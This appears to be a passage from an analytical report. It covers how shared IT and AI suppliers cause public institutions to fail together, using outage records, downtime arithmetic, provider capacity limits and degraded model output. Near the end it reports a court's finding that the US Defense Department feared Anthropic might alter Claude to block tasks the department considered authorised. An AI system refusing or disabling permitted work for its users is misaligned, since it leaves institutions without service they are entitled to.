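Of these outages, the one caused by the Daejeon fire probably came closest to institutional paralysis. It hit many national bodies at once, and several tasks could not wait until it ended. A family arranging a cremation, for example, needs a booking within days. But some of the bodies able to take over were still working. Local governments could open counters, and the police could help the fire service. There is no evidence that emergency crews stopped responding.

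### What improvisation requires

Officials often cope better than a list of broken systems suggests. Shay Cleary, the National Center for State Courts consultant who pointed to courts' manual plans in November 2026, told Lotz that court staff "can figure out how to do things right". Events in Kansas support his view, as do smaller examples from South Korea. When the fire stopped visitors from entering their Korean address on an online arrival form, immigration officers checked and typed in the addresses themselves, according to the Korean Ministry of Justice's *Korea’s E-Arrival Card System Fully Operational* (2025). The address service was back within three days.

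This evidence is biased, however, because people notice an improvised procedure that works, while a request that never arrives may leave no record. The successful cases also happened under conditions that may not hold in another outage.

Working through an outage requires staff who know the manual procedure. In Ellis County, Kansas, many court employees had never filed documents on paper and "had to basically learn a new job", their administrator told Zweygardt (2024) in *Ellis County District Court back to normal operations following cyberattack*. They had weeks to learn it, but a 911 dispatcher would have only minutes, so 911 centres have to practise beforehand. Fewer staff will probably know the manual procedures as experienced employees retire and AI tools take over more of the work.

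The office also needs equipment and information that do not depend on the failed system. The Ellis County court had got rid of its filing cabinets and had nowhere to put the paper. In Daejeon, the manuals were stored on PCs, according to *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은 PC 속에…국정자원 화재 '총체적 부실'* (김, 2026), an article on the state audit of the fire. Kansas directed lawyers who needed paper forms to another judicial body's website, which was still working, but printed forms would have been safer.

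Staff can open a new case with paper forms, but much urgent work depends on old records. A judge deciding whether to release someone needs to know about earlier convictions and existing protection orders, and a doctor needs to know about allergies. Staff can print a short list of such facts every day for the cases likely to come up next, but they cannot print the whole archive.

Finally, the amount of work has to be manageable for as long as the outage lasts. Kansas court employees worked evenings, weekends and holidays, which people can't do indefinitely. The Ellis County court closed early every weekday for four months to deal with the paperwork. When only one office is down, neighbouring offices can lend it staff. In Kansas, much of that help came from clerks whose own courts had finished their backlogs, so it was not available during the first weeks, when every court had the same problem.

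## Whether shared suppliers mean fewer failures or only simultaneous ones

A county court that runs its own email server will probably lose email more often than one that shares a large supplier with the police and the hospital, but it is less likely to lose it on the same day as they do. Supporters of large suppliers argue that each institution loses fewer hours of service, while critics reply that the remaining outages now happen at the same time. Both can be right, so the choice depends on how much worse it is for ten institutions to fail together than separately.

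### How much downtime a large supplier saves

A large supplier can afford engineers on duty all night and spare machines in another building, which a county court can't. *PCRAFT* (2022), a study of how many machines a service needs, tested clusters with simulated hardware crashes. Without spares, a ten-machine cluster on the owner's premises reached only 10 per cent availability, against a target of 99.9 per cent. In the cloud, one spare could be enough to meet the target, probably because a customer can start a replacement without waiting for a repair.

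Real downtime is harder to compare. Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues (2025) call the reliability of cloud services "poorly understood" in *Cloud Uptime Archive*. They collected failure reports from users and operators and found that services people use directly fail less often than the infrastructure they run on, probably because the services' designers planned for faults.

A fair test would follow the same institution before and after it moved to a supplier, but the published figures allow only a rougher comparison. *Performability Evaluation of Load Balancing and Fail-over Strategies for Medical Information Systems* gives about 13 hours of downtime a year for a Salt Lake City hospital's computer system. A busy urban emergency department was without its electronic records for 58 hours between May 2016 and December 2017, or about 35 hours a year. By comparison, *soCloud* (2014) cites an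 average of 7.5 hours a year across 13 well-known cloud services.

On these numbers, a cloud service has a fifth to a half of the downtime of a hospital's own system. But the figures come from different years and different kinds of software, and a hospital that moves to the cloud can still lose its internet connection. *Cloud Adoption A Modern Approach* (2023), a case study of one organisation's business software, found that unplanned downtime on the organisation's own machines was already very close to what cloud companies promised.

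Some users can also lose service for much longer than the average. Gmail was down for an average of 10 to 15 minutes a month in 2008, but *The Cloud's Cloudy Moment* (2013) calculates that an unlucky user could have lost it for about 71.5 hours that year.

Another argument for large suppliers is that they repair faults faster, though their customers can do little to help. Christopher Marcum, a former White House policy official, complained in FedScoop's *Closed-source software makes for a bad government IT outlook* (2026) that during the November 2026 outage, agencies could only wait while Microsoft looked for the fault. He argued that with open-source software, they could have lent staff to the search. He accepted that this alone would not have prevented the outage. Outside helpers would also have needed access to Microsoft's servers.

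### The monoculture argument

The best-known case against concentration is *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a report by seven security experts for a trade association that had long opposed Microsoft's dominance. It compared the world's computers to a monoculture, a farm that grows only one crop. Windows had 94 per cent of the American consumer market, so a worm that could infect one computer could infect nearly all of them.

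"CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" (2003) argued that spare computers protect against random faults but do little against a flaw they all share. It recommended using different kinds of computer, with no operating system running on more than half of the machines in a government or a critical industry.

A rival trade group that included Microsoft dismissed the report as "marketing by fear" (Mark, 2003, *Microsoft*). Both groups had commercial interests in the dispute, but other critics raised practical objections.

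One argument for sharing suppliers is cost. In Geer and Aucsmith (2003), *Monoculture*, Dave Aucsmith replied to Geer that an airline standardises its aircraft to make buying and maintenance cheaper, rather than buying many types in case a design defect grounds one of them. This reasoning works for one airline, whose passengers can fly with a competitor if its fleet is grounded, but it works less well for a whole country's courts, which have no competitor to take their cases.

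RedMonk's *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003) pointed out that diversity also creates work, because staff who add a second operating system have to watch for flaws in both. Schneier, who had helped write the 2003 report against monoculture, later shared some of these doubts in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He argued that one system secured by experts is safer than two maintained by less expert staff, and that an attacker can enter a mixed network through its weakest part.

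Schneier also thought the farming comparison exaggerated how alike computers are. The Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, because computers with the same operating system had different firewalls, settings and updates. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, favoured a monoculture but suggested creating such differences deliberately through "automated diversity", in which software varies each copy of a program so that an attack that works on one copy may fail on another.

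These replies are weaker for hosted services than for the computers of 2003. Two courts with the same operating system still have separate machines, and the CrowdStrike file crashed less than 1 per cent of Windows computers. But if the courts use the same hosted email, they may depend on the same servers, which is why differences in their own settings did not help in November 2026. Automated diversity also defends mainly against attackers, and an ordinary programming error can survive in every copy.

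*The Cyber Monoculture Risk* (Rosenzweig, 2021) takes the middle position that the risk is manageable for most systems but not for those of governments. The public sector's dependence on the same few suppliers therefore matters more than those suppliers' share of the whole market.

### How concentrated government hosting is

Researchers can measure some of this dependence from public DNS records, which show where an organisation's email arrives and which network hosts its website. *Municipalytics* (Holzbauer, Gegenhuber and Ullrich, 2026) does this for municipalities in 30 European countries. It scores each country's concentration, where 0 means an even spread among providers and anything above 0.18 counts as high. Email was the most concentrated service, with 17 of the 30 countries scoring above 0.18.

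| Country | Concentration score for municipal email |
|---|---|
| Iceland | 0.79 |
| Finland | 0.61 |
| Netherlands | 0.57 |
| Germany | 0.06 |
| Hungary | 0.05 |

Microsoft handles email for 78 per cent of Finnish municipalities and up to 90 per cent of Icelandic ones. An outage like the one in November 2026 could therefore stop email at most Finnish municipalities, but at a much smaller share of German ones.

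Using domestic companies does not necessarily reduce concentration. Germany and Slovenia both host about 95 per cent of their municipal websites domestically, but many companies share the hosting in Germany, while one company hosts 66 per cent of Slovenia's municipal websites.

Government-owned infrastructure can also cause many services to fail at once, as South Korea's data centre fire showed. *Of Choices and Control* (Kumar, Carisimo and colleagues, 2024) examined national government websites in 61 countries. Of the 19 countries that relied mainly on government networks, 12 delivered more than half of their content through a single network. Only 8 of the 25 that relied mainly on global companies did so. However, different countries use many of the same global companies, and Cloudflare served 49 of the 61 governments. A country that relies on global companies may therefore depend less on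 a single network but share more suppliers with other governments.

Organisations are still moving away from in-house systems, at least for email. In 2016, 44.6 per cent of popular internet domains that accepted email ran their own mail server. Berezin, writing for RIPE Labs, reports that the share had fallen to 22.4 per cent by July 2026, when Google and Microsoft received the mail for 38.6 per cent of these domains. The domains include businesses as well as public bodies.

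Such surveys cannot show how much an institution needs each supplier, because they count connections, and losing a single login service may do more harm than losing dozens of minor ones. Computer Weekly's *Data dive* found 2,823 connections to outside and internal systems at 19 British government departments and 10 councils. Microsoft, Google and AWS accounted for 867 of them, and the government's own or local infrastructure for 1,894.

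The same survey found that departments often use different suppliers for different jobs, which adds dependencies without adding backups. A task might need one company to check the user's identity, another to direct web traffic and a third to run the servers. If each is down for 4.38 hours a year, at separate times, the task stops for about 13 hours a year.

### Ten institutions on separate or shared servers

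Suppose ten institutions each run their own servers, which are down 0.5 per cent of the time, or 43.8 hours a year. Together they lose 438 institution-hours. If they move to one shared service that is down 0.05 per cent of the time, each loses 4.38 hours and the total falls to 43.8 institution-hours.

If failures on the separate servers are independent, five or more institutions are down at the same time for about 0.025 seconds a year, whereas all ten are down together on the shared service for 4.38 hours a year.

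To compare these outcomes, let the harm per hour be kᵃ when k institutions are down. Ten institutions failing together then cause 10 times as much harm per hour as one if a is 1, 100 times as much if a is 2, and 1,000 times as much if a is 3. The table also includes a compromise similar to the 2003 proposal, in which the ten institutions are split evenly between two independent services, each as reliable as the single shared service.

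| Harm per hour grows with | Separate servers | One shared service | Two shared services |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number down (a = 1) | 438 | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| Its square (a = 2) | 458 | 438 | 219 |
| Its cube (a = 3) | 498 | 4,380 | 1,097 |

Sharing is ten times better than using separate servers in the first row and almost equal in the second. In the third, separate servers are nearly nine times better.

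The tipping point depends on two numbers. If the shared service has 1/r of the downtime of separate servers, and n institutions use it, sharing does less harm when roughly

a < 1 + log r / log n

The limit is 2 when r and n are both 10. The hospital and cloud figures above suggest that r may be between 2 and 5, which would put the limit for ten institutions between 1.3 and 1.7. The limit also falls as more institutions join, and is about 1.5 for 100 institutions and an r of 10.

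Two services do much better than one against independent faults, although Schneier's claim that two systems are "little better than one" may be true against a determined attacker. Compared with a single service, two cut the harm by half in the second row and by three-quarters in the third, and all ten institutions are down together for only about eight seconds a year. These results hold only if the two services have no common weakness and each institution needs only one of them.

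Separate servers may also be less independent than the example assumes. If a tenth of their downtime has a common cause, such as a bad update to security software, all ten are down together for 4.38 hours a year. That is as much simultaneous downtime as the shared service has, and each server also fails on its own at other times. Separation is worth paying for only if the institutions' systems really differ.

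An institution choosing a supplier for itself has good reason to join the shared one, because its downtime falls from 43.8 hours to 4.38. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) models a similar problem in banking. A bank that spreads its investments is less likely to fail, but if many banks spread them in the same way, they are more likely to fail together. A court administrator is not responsible for what happens when the hospital and the police are down too, so the market can become more concentrated than is good for the public.

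Experience can also mislead administrators. If all the shared service's downtime came in outages as long as Microsoft's in November 2026, one would occur about every five and a half years, and administrators would see no downtime in between.

### How steeply harm grows

When institutions stand in for one another, harm should grow faster than the number that fail, because fewer are left to do the extra work. If a quarter of a region's hospitals stop taking ambulances and the rest divide those ambulances equally, each receives a third more than usual. If half stop, the rest receive twice as many as usual, and if three-quarters stop, four times as many.

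The 2021 ransomware attack in San Diego fits the start of this pattern. It hit about a quarter of the region's hospital care, and ambulance arrivals at two nearby emergency departments rose by about a third. Dameff and colleagues found that daily visits there rose by only 15 per cent, but the number of patients who left without being seen more than doubled, so at least one kind of harm grew much faster than the workload.

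The most urgent care held up better. Confirmed strokes at the two departments rose from 22 to 47, but patients did not wait longer for brain scans. Staff could still put the sickest patients first when a quarter of the region's hospital capacity was disrupted, but it is unknown whether they could have done so with half of it disrupted.

For institutions that work together, simultaneous failures can be less harmful than scattered ones. Suppose a criminal hearing needs the court, the prosecutor, the police and the prison, and each is down 0.5 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, at least one is down about 2 per cent of the time. If they always fail together, the hearing is impossible only 0.5 per cent of the time. Shared failures can also make missed deadlines easier to handle. Brazil could suspend deadlines for everyone in November 2026, whereas a lawyer whose own server fails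 has to ask for an extension.

There is little evidence from larger failures. The WannaCry ransomware infected more than 80 hospitals in Britain's National Health Service in 2017. A later analysis, which Dameff and colleagues cite, found no difference in mortality between that week and normal periods. This is some evidence that harm does not grow very steeply with the size of a failure, but the attack lasted less than a day, and most of the harm from delayed treatment would not show up in death rates.

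*Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* reports that when an electronic records system failed at several emergency departments, staff had much more work, but the effect on crowding varied. Preparation probably explained part of the variation. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* notes a lack of general data on how such failures affect patients' health.

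So nobody has measured *a*, and it probably differs between tasks. The case for using different suppliers is strongest for neighbouring hospitals and 911 centres, which take over one another's urgent work, and weakest for offices whose work can wait or that can do little without one another.

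## How AI inference is supplied and how it fails for many users at once

A county court can run its own email server, but it would struggle to run a leading AI model, which needs expensive chips and specialists to operate them. Most public bodies that use such models therefore rent inference from a few large companies. Two bodies that choose different AI products may still depend on the same model, cloud or chips.

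### The layers behind one answer

Suppose a benefits officer asks an AI assistant to summarise a claimant's file. The request passes through eight layers before an answer comes back.

| Layer | What it does | Large suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Shows the chat window and adds documents and tools | Microsoft, the model providers and many smaller companies |
| Sign-in | Checks who the user is | The application's maker or the institution's office supplier |
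| Gateway | Directs requests to models and tracks usage | Cloudflare and others, though some customers use none |
| Model provider | Supplies the model | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic |
| Serving software | Runs the model on the chips | Usually the provider or the host |
| Cloud host | Owns the computers | AWS, Microsoft and Google |
| AI chips | Do the calculations | Nvidia, Google and Amazon |
| Power and cooling | Keep the chips running | The local grid and the data centre's own equipment |

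A handful of companies do much of the business in AI models, hosting and chips, and Google is active in all three. Exact shares are hard to establish because one request can count as business for several companies. For example, a request to Claude through Google's cloud uses Anthropic's model, Google's computers and possibly Google's chips.

If an application fails, only its users lose service, and the model behind it may still be working. But a sign-in fault can stop several products at once. On 28 April 2026, such a fault kept people out of Claude's website and caused errors for programs that use the model, according to Anthropic's *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API* (2026). It lasted 78 minutes and also affected Claude for Government, the company's version for public bodies.

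A gateway can send requests to another model when one fails, but the gateway can also fail. Cloudflare's *AI Gateway* (2026) reported errors on 26 November in requests to Google's Gemini 4 models. The affected customers both reached and paid for Gemini through Cloudflare, so customers who dealt with Google directly may have noticed nothing.

A fault at the model provider reaches every application built on its service. According to Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2025), a mistake in the company's network settings on 14 December 2025 stopped requests to several Claude models from reaching the servers. An office using AI products from three different companies could have lost all three that afternoon if each relied on the affected models through Anthropic's service.

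The serving software loads the model onto the chips, groups users' requests and produces each answer piece by piece. Faults in this software may affect only one model or one kind of chip, and they can change answers as well as stop them.

A cloud host's failure can disrupt several AI providers at once, but usually in only one place. On 28 August 2026, a problem at a cloud company disrupted Claude Code, a programming tool, and Claude Cowork, an assistant for office work, for three hours, according to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors on Claude Code and Claude Cowork* (2026). Anthropic's notice did not name the cloud company, which shows how hard it can be for customers to find out which companies their supplier depends on.

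If a chip factory closed, the chips already in data centres would keep working, and the harm would appear over months as a shortage. A power or cooling failure causes harm much sooner. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (Millward, 2026) describes how overheating in May at one of AWS's busiest data centres interrupted virtual servers and storage. The London power failure in October also affected a Google service that runs AI models.

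*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) examined incidents at Microsoft and found that infrastructure was the main cause. The time engineers needed to limit the damage also differed markedly from the time needed for other cloud services.

### One model on several clouds, and several models on one

Customers can reach Claude through Anthropic's own service, AWS or Google's Vertex AI, according to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). A ministry that uses the same Claude model through both AWS and Google may still have the Google copy if AWS fails, but it loses both if the model has a flaw or Anthropic retires it.

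Vertex AI also offers Google's Gemini models. A ministry that uses both Claude and Gemini there can still use Gemini if Claude has a flaw, but a failure of Vertex AI could stop both.

Each ministry could claim to have two suppliers, but the ministries are protected against different faults. The same distinction applies between institutions. If a court uses Claude through AWS and the police use it through Google, they have contracts with different companies, but a change to the model could affect both on the same day.

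### The record of AI outages

AI services have failed for many of the same reasons as other cloud services.

| Start date (UTC) | Service | Approximate duration | Published cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2025 | ChatGPT and OpenAI's models | 15 hours to full recovery | An update cut chips off from the network |
| 14 December 2025 | Claude | 1 hour 20 minutes | Wrong network settings |
| 21 January 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 hour 25 minutes | Too little computing capacity |
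| 3 June 2026 | ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming tool | 2 hours 15 minutes | A settings change overloaded a shared system |
| 10 June 2026 | Gemini | 7 hours, then a relapse | An overloaded database |
| 5 August 2026 | Claude | 7 hours | None |
| 24 August 2026 | Claude | 2 hours 45 minutes | None |

The ChatGPT outage of June 2025 resembled the CrowdStrike failure of the year before. According to OpenAI, a routine daily update to its servers' operating system restarted a network program, which conflicted with another and deleted the routing information the servers needed to reach the rest of the network. The servers' chips still worked, but other computers could not reach them.

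At the peak, about 35 per cent of ChatGPT requests and 25 per cent of requests from other companies' programs failed. The worst period ran from 2 a.m. to 8 a.m. in California, which was 10 a.m. to 4 p.m. in London, so British offices had no reliable service for most of the working day. Engineers had no emergency tool for reconnecting the servers, so they had to reinstall the servers' software. OpenAI has since turned off automatic daily updates on these servers.

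A year later, a single change to OpenAI's settings caused three symptoms. An internal program began repeatedly opening connections to a shared system, which used up capacity that other services needed. OpenAI (2026) reports that some ChatGPT users could not log in, programs received answers more slowly, and OpenAI's programming tool rejected requests with an error that normally means a customer has sent too many. An institution that saw this error might have looked for the fault in its own usage.

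### How a list of tools stopped Gemini

Google's *Incident affecting Gemini* (2026) traces the Gemini outage of 10 June 2026 to the database that lists the tools the model can use, such as a search engine. The application looks up this list when someone sends Gemini a question.

Google reduces the load on the database by keeping recent results in a cache, a temporary store that answers most lookups. But each result expired after one minute, and many database rows had the same empty value in one field, which concentrated lookups on a small part of the database. The system was already close to its limit when traffic rose that morning. Lookups began to fail, so fewer results reached the cache and even more lookups went to the database.

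Google reported that the share of lookups answered by the cache fell to 50 per cent and that database calls rose more than tenfold. These figures are consistent if the cache normally answers about 95 per cent of lookups. The database would then normally receive 5 lookups in every 100, and 50 when the cache answers only half, which is ten times as many.

Half of all Gemini prompts failed, for paying organisations as well as the public. Engineers limited the lookups, spread the rows more evenly and made the cache keep results for 20 minutes. ThousandEyes (2026) found no problem reaching Gemini's outer servers from the internet, and recorded a second disruption of about two hours that evening. The models could probably have answered throughout. An institution with a copy of Gemini on another cloud might have been able to use it, but staff who knew only the Gemini application could not.

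### Claude in August 2026

Claude had so many outages in August 2026 that Haranas counts them together as one of the year's ten biggest cloud outages. On 5 August, errors affected four of the main Claude models. *Is Claude down for you?* (McNeal, 2026) puts the start at about 3 a.m. US Eastern time, and *Degraded performance of multiple models* (IsDown, 2026) gives the duration as about seven hours.

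Anthropic then logged 15 incidents between 12 and 24 August. Some were brief, such as two sign-in failures on the same day that lasted six and eight minutes. Others lasted hours, including one that ran from the evening of 14 August until after midnight (UTC). Earlier on 14 August, an invalid security certificate had made the status page hard to reach.

Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) reports that another outage on 24 August affected the chatbot, the programming tool, the office assistant and the service that other companies' programs use. The Next Web's *Claude outage hits multiple models again* described these products as "one unavailable dependency" for their users. Anthropic said it had identified the cause but did not publish it, so customers could not tell whether the August outages had one cause or many. That matters for estimating β, the share of downtime with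 a common cause, because a second product protects against a fault only if the fault does not affect it too.

Anthropic reported that its service for other companies' programs was available 99.46 per cent of the time over the 90 days to 26 August. That leaves nearly 12 hours of downtime, or about 47 hours a year at the same rate. The cloud services in the previous section averaged 7.5 hours of downtime a year, and the imaginary institutions with their own servers had 43.8. August was probably an unusually bad month, and the figure depends on how Anthropic counts partial outages. Even so, institutions cannot assume that AI rented from a large company will be as reliable as other cloud services.

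Claude for Government had no recorded downtime in the same 90 days. This suggests that separating it from the ordinary service protected it from the August faults, though it may also have had less traffic. The April sign-in fault had affected both services, so they were not fully separate.

### AI and the cloud and office outages

The AWS outage of October 2025 could have stopped an AI application without disrupting any model. An application that ran in Virginia and stored its users' conversations in DynamoDB would have lost access to them for almost three hours, and might then have been unable to start new servers when American offices opened.

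The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026 affected some Claude services as well as Copilot. Anthropic's notice, as ABC News reported it, does not identify the affected Claude functions, but they were probably those that read Microsoft mail or files, since a model can answer questions without Outlook. On 20 August, a similar fault had cut Claude's connections to Google's documents and chat, but Claude's main functions kept working.

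The difference may be small for an official, because an assistant that can still write but cannot open a claimant's file cannot summarise it. Haranas also lists OpenAI among the companies affected in November, but it is unclear whether the problem affected ChatGPT or only OpenAI's own staff.

### Why another provider may have no room

If three providers were each down 0.54 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all three would be down together for about five seconds a year. Switching between them could therefore give nearly perfect protection, but it works for everyone only if the remaining providers have room for the failed one's customers.

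Suppose three providers serve 40, 35 and 25 per cent of demand, and each could handle 10 per cent more than it does now. If the largest fails, the other two can increase what they serve from 60 to 66 per cent of total demand. The remaining 34 per cent goes unserved even if every customer can switch instantly.

More generally, if the failed provider has a share m of demand and each of the others has headroom h, the unserved share is

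m − h(1 − m)

Everyone gets an answer only if h is at least m/(1 − m).

| Share of the provider that fails | Demand left unserved with 10 per cent headroom | Headroom needed to serve everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | 34 per cent | 67 per cent |
| 35 per cent | 28.5 per cent | 54 per cent |
| 25 per cent | 17.5 per cent | 33 per cent |

The shares and the headroom are assumptions, but providers have good reason to keep little spare capacity. AI chips are expensive, and demand has grown so quickly that companies can sell almost any capacity they add. In January 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned errors for nearly an hour and a half because Anthropic had not assigned enough computing capacity to it (Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2026)). Engineers fixed the problem by adding servers.

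In April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's annual revenue rate had more than tripled since the end of 2025, to $30 billion, and that the company was promising more capacity in the coming months. If usage grew at the same pace, tripling in four months, spare capacity of 10 per cent would run out in about ten days. Revenue is only a rough guide to usage, but a provider growing this fast has to keep adding chips just to maintain the same spare capacity.

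Ordinary web hosting also runs short of capacity, as customers found when they tried to leave the failed London zone, but a website can run on almost any server. A large model needs particular chips and software adapted to them. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and each kind requires its own optimisations, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Idle chips of one kind therefore cannot immediately run a model prepared for another.

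Automatic retries can make a shortage worse. Suppose customers send 100 requests a minute and the servers can answer 75. If nobody retries, 25 fail. If every program tries up to four times, the servers still answer only 75 a minute but receive about 256 attempts, 71 per cent of which fail. A court whose program retries more often than others may get more answers, leaving fewer for everyone else. The load could also cause a further failure if rejecting requests takes up the servers' time. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in systems that use several AI providers, documents such "cascading retry storms" in simple failover designs.

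Public bodies could still get service even if other customers did not. If the public bodies using the failed provider accounted for 2 per cent of total demand, the surviving providers could serve them all from their 6 points of spare capacity, provided they gave them priority. This requires a prior agreement, because a provider cannot easily judge during an outage which new customers have urgent work. Priority also helps only when capacity is short. In the OpenAI outage of June 2026, customers who had paid for priority still waited, because the delay occurred before their requests reached the model.

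### When the answers get worse

Unlike a failed email server, which sends no email, a faulty AI service may keep answering. FailureAtlas concludes that the most dangerous faults are those in which the server reports success but the answer is wrong. Ordinary monitoring misses these faults because it looks for errors and delays.

In August and early September 2025, three separate faults lowered the quality of Claude's answers. InfoQ's account, based on Anthropic's report, describes them as follows:

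- A routing error sent some requests to servers set up for a different length of text. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent of requests to the Sonnet 4 model.
- A wrong setting on servers with Google's chips corrupted some of the text that three models produced. Sonnet 4 had this problem from 25 August to 2 September.
- A compiler, which translates programs into instructions for a chip, contained a hidden bug. It interfered with the step that picks out the likeliest next words, and affected the Haiku 3.5 model for almost two weeks.

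The routing error lasted about a month, from 5 August to 4 September, according to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025). Every outage in the table above was far shorter. Each fault produced different symptoms on different chips and at different rates, so users' complaints did not point to a single cause. Anthropic stated that it never lowers quality because of demand and attributed the problems to these faults alone.

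A single institution would have had little chance of detecting them. Suppose a model normally gets 2 per cent of summaries wrong and a fault raises this to 3 per cent. Staff would need to check about 1,400 summaries to have an 80 per cent chance of noticing the change, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. Few offices could do this every week, but 14 offices using the same supplier's model could find the fault more easily by checking 100 summaries each and combining their results.

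Sharing a model also makes its errors harder to catch and correct. If a benefits office and the tribunal that hears appeals both rely on the same faulty model, the tribunal may repeat the office's mistake instead of catching it. Once the fault is known, somebody has to find the affected decisions. An office that writes 1,000 summaries a day would produce 30,000 during a month-long fault, and it might have to check them all unless it had recorded which model wrote each one and when.

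A change in the application can also lower quality, even if the model stays the same. Users of Claude's programming tool complained in March and April 2026, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three changes. On 4 March, the company reduced how long the model reasoned by default, to make it faster, and reversed this on 7 April after complaints. A bug introduced on 26 March repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, which made it forgetful. On 16 April, Anthropic instructed the model to keep its text short, which lowered its score on one test by 3 per cent.

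Programs that reached the models directly did not have these problems, so a ministry that tested the model that way before buying the tool would not have found them. Anthropic's own tests did not initially reproduce the problems either, and the bug had passed reviews by both people and software. The company chose the shorter reasoning time deliberately, however, and told users about it. A trade-off that is reasonable for most of a supplier's customers can be wrong for a court or a hospital.

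### When someone decides to end access

An institution can also lose an AI service that is working properly, most routinely when the provider retires an old model. Models change quickly. Anthropic's incident reports concern Sonnet 4 in August 2025, Sonnet 4.5 in January 2026 and Sonnet 5 in August 2026. A replacement may be better overall but respond differently to instructions written for its predecessor, so the institution has to test its work again.

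A supplier can also suspend an account it suspects of misuse. Police and courts handle descriptions of violence and fraud, which an automated check could mistake for attempts to commit them. A suspension would normally affect one institution, but if a ministry buys AI for 40 agencies through one account, all 40 could lose access at once.

Governments can end many institutions' access to AI at once. The clearest case is the dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, now also called the Department of War. Anthropic's contracts prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", but the department wanted permission to use it for any lawful purpose. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27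 February 2026 to accept the department's terms, and it refused on 26 February.

On 3 March, Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. The order came from the customer's own leadership, so even offices satisfied with Claude had to give it up.

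In the summer, a federal judge in California found that the department had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington considered a different legal rule and upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority said the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to block tasks the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic disagreed with the ruling and was considering further review.

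Each side's case therefore involved control over the other's access. The department feared that a supplier could disable functions it relied on, so it removed the supplier. The 180 days ended on 2 September, more than three weeks before the appeals court ruled, so offices could not safely wait for the courts to look for a replacement. It is unclear how much work the removal disrupted.

Withdrawal differs from an outage because engineers cannot restore the service, so the institution has to replace it. If finding, testing and approving a replacement takes longer than the notice period, the institution goes without the service for the difference. An office that needs nine months to replace a service has a gap of about three months if it gets 180 days' notice, and the full nine months if it gets none.

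Sanctions can take effect with very little notice, and a foreign institution may have no say in them. Lotz reported that this danger led the International Criminal Court in the Netherlands to give up Microsoft's software. A court that uses an American AI model could face the same danger, and a second American model would offer little protection if both companies had to comply with the sanctions.

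## Whether an AI outage could paralyse several institutions today

The AI outages of 2025 and 2026 interrupted chatbots, programming tools and office assistants, but none is known to have stopped urgent work at several public bodies at once. Whether a future outage could do so depends largely on what officials use AI for and how much of their work they can do without it.

### Three degrees of dependence

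Suppose an office receives *a* cases per day, and its staff could finish *c* of them without AI. The office then depends on AI to one of three degrees.

| Degree | Cases staff can finish without AI | Effect of an outage |
|---|---|---|
| Optional aid | All of them (c ≥ a) | Work takes more effort, but no backlog forms |
| Added capacity | Some of them (0 < c < a) | The backlog grows by a − c cases a day |
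| Required step | None (c = 0) | Every case stops |

An office can become more dependent on AI without changing its software. If it receives 400 cases a day and could finish 420 by hand, AI is an optional aid. If it then cuts a tenth of its staff because AI saves them time, the remaining staff could finish only 378 by hand, and each day of an outage would leave 22 cases undone. If it also requires every case to go through the AI tool, an outage stops work on all 400.

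### Assistants and police reports

General assistants, which answer questions and draft or summarise text, are widespread in government. All staff at the UK Ministry of Justice can use Microsoft's Copilot Chat, according to the ministry's *AI Action Plan Explorer*. An official quoted in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* said more than three-quarters of major US agencies had each given at least 10,000 employees access to a leading chatbot.

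Institutions can adopt AI very quickly. The number of people using commercial AI tools at the US Defense Department rose from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million by June 2026, according to *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the department's own platform, GenAI.mil, had 1.7 million users by the end of August.

These figures measure the use of AI rather than the need for it. Lopez reports in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff to use AI "every single day", but staff who follow that instruction can still write a memo without AI. Rogelberg cites a survey in which more than half of workers had bypassed AI tools and done the work by hand.

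Drafting police reports is another optional use of AI. Draft One, made by the body-camera company Axon, drafts reports from the camera's audio. A controlled study at the police department in Manchester, New Hampshire, found no meaningful time savings, according to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*. Officers felt more efficient, but they had to check and correct the drafts and still had to enter other data themselves.

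Axon told Proof News that the tool had saved 2.2 million minutes across 100,000 reports, or 22 minutes per report. An officer with three reports to write during an outage would still get them written. The work would take about an hour longer if Axon's figure is right, or no longer than usual if the Manchester result is typical.

Official inventories give little information about how much agencies depend on AI. The US inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 uses of AI at 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Only about half, 1,818, were in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*. FedScoop reports that 12 per cent were "high-impact", so agencies must follow minimum practices for managing their risks.

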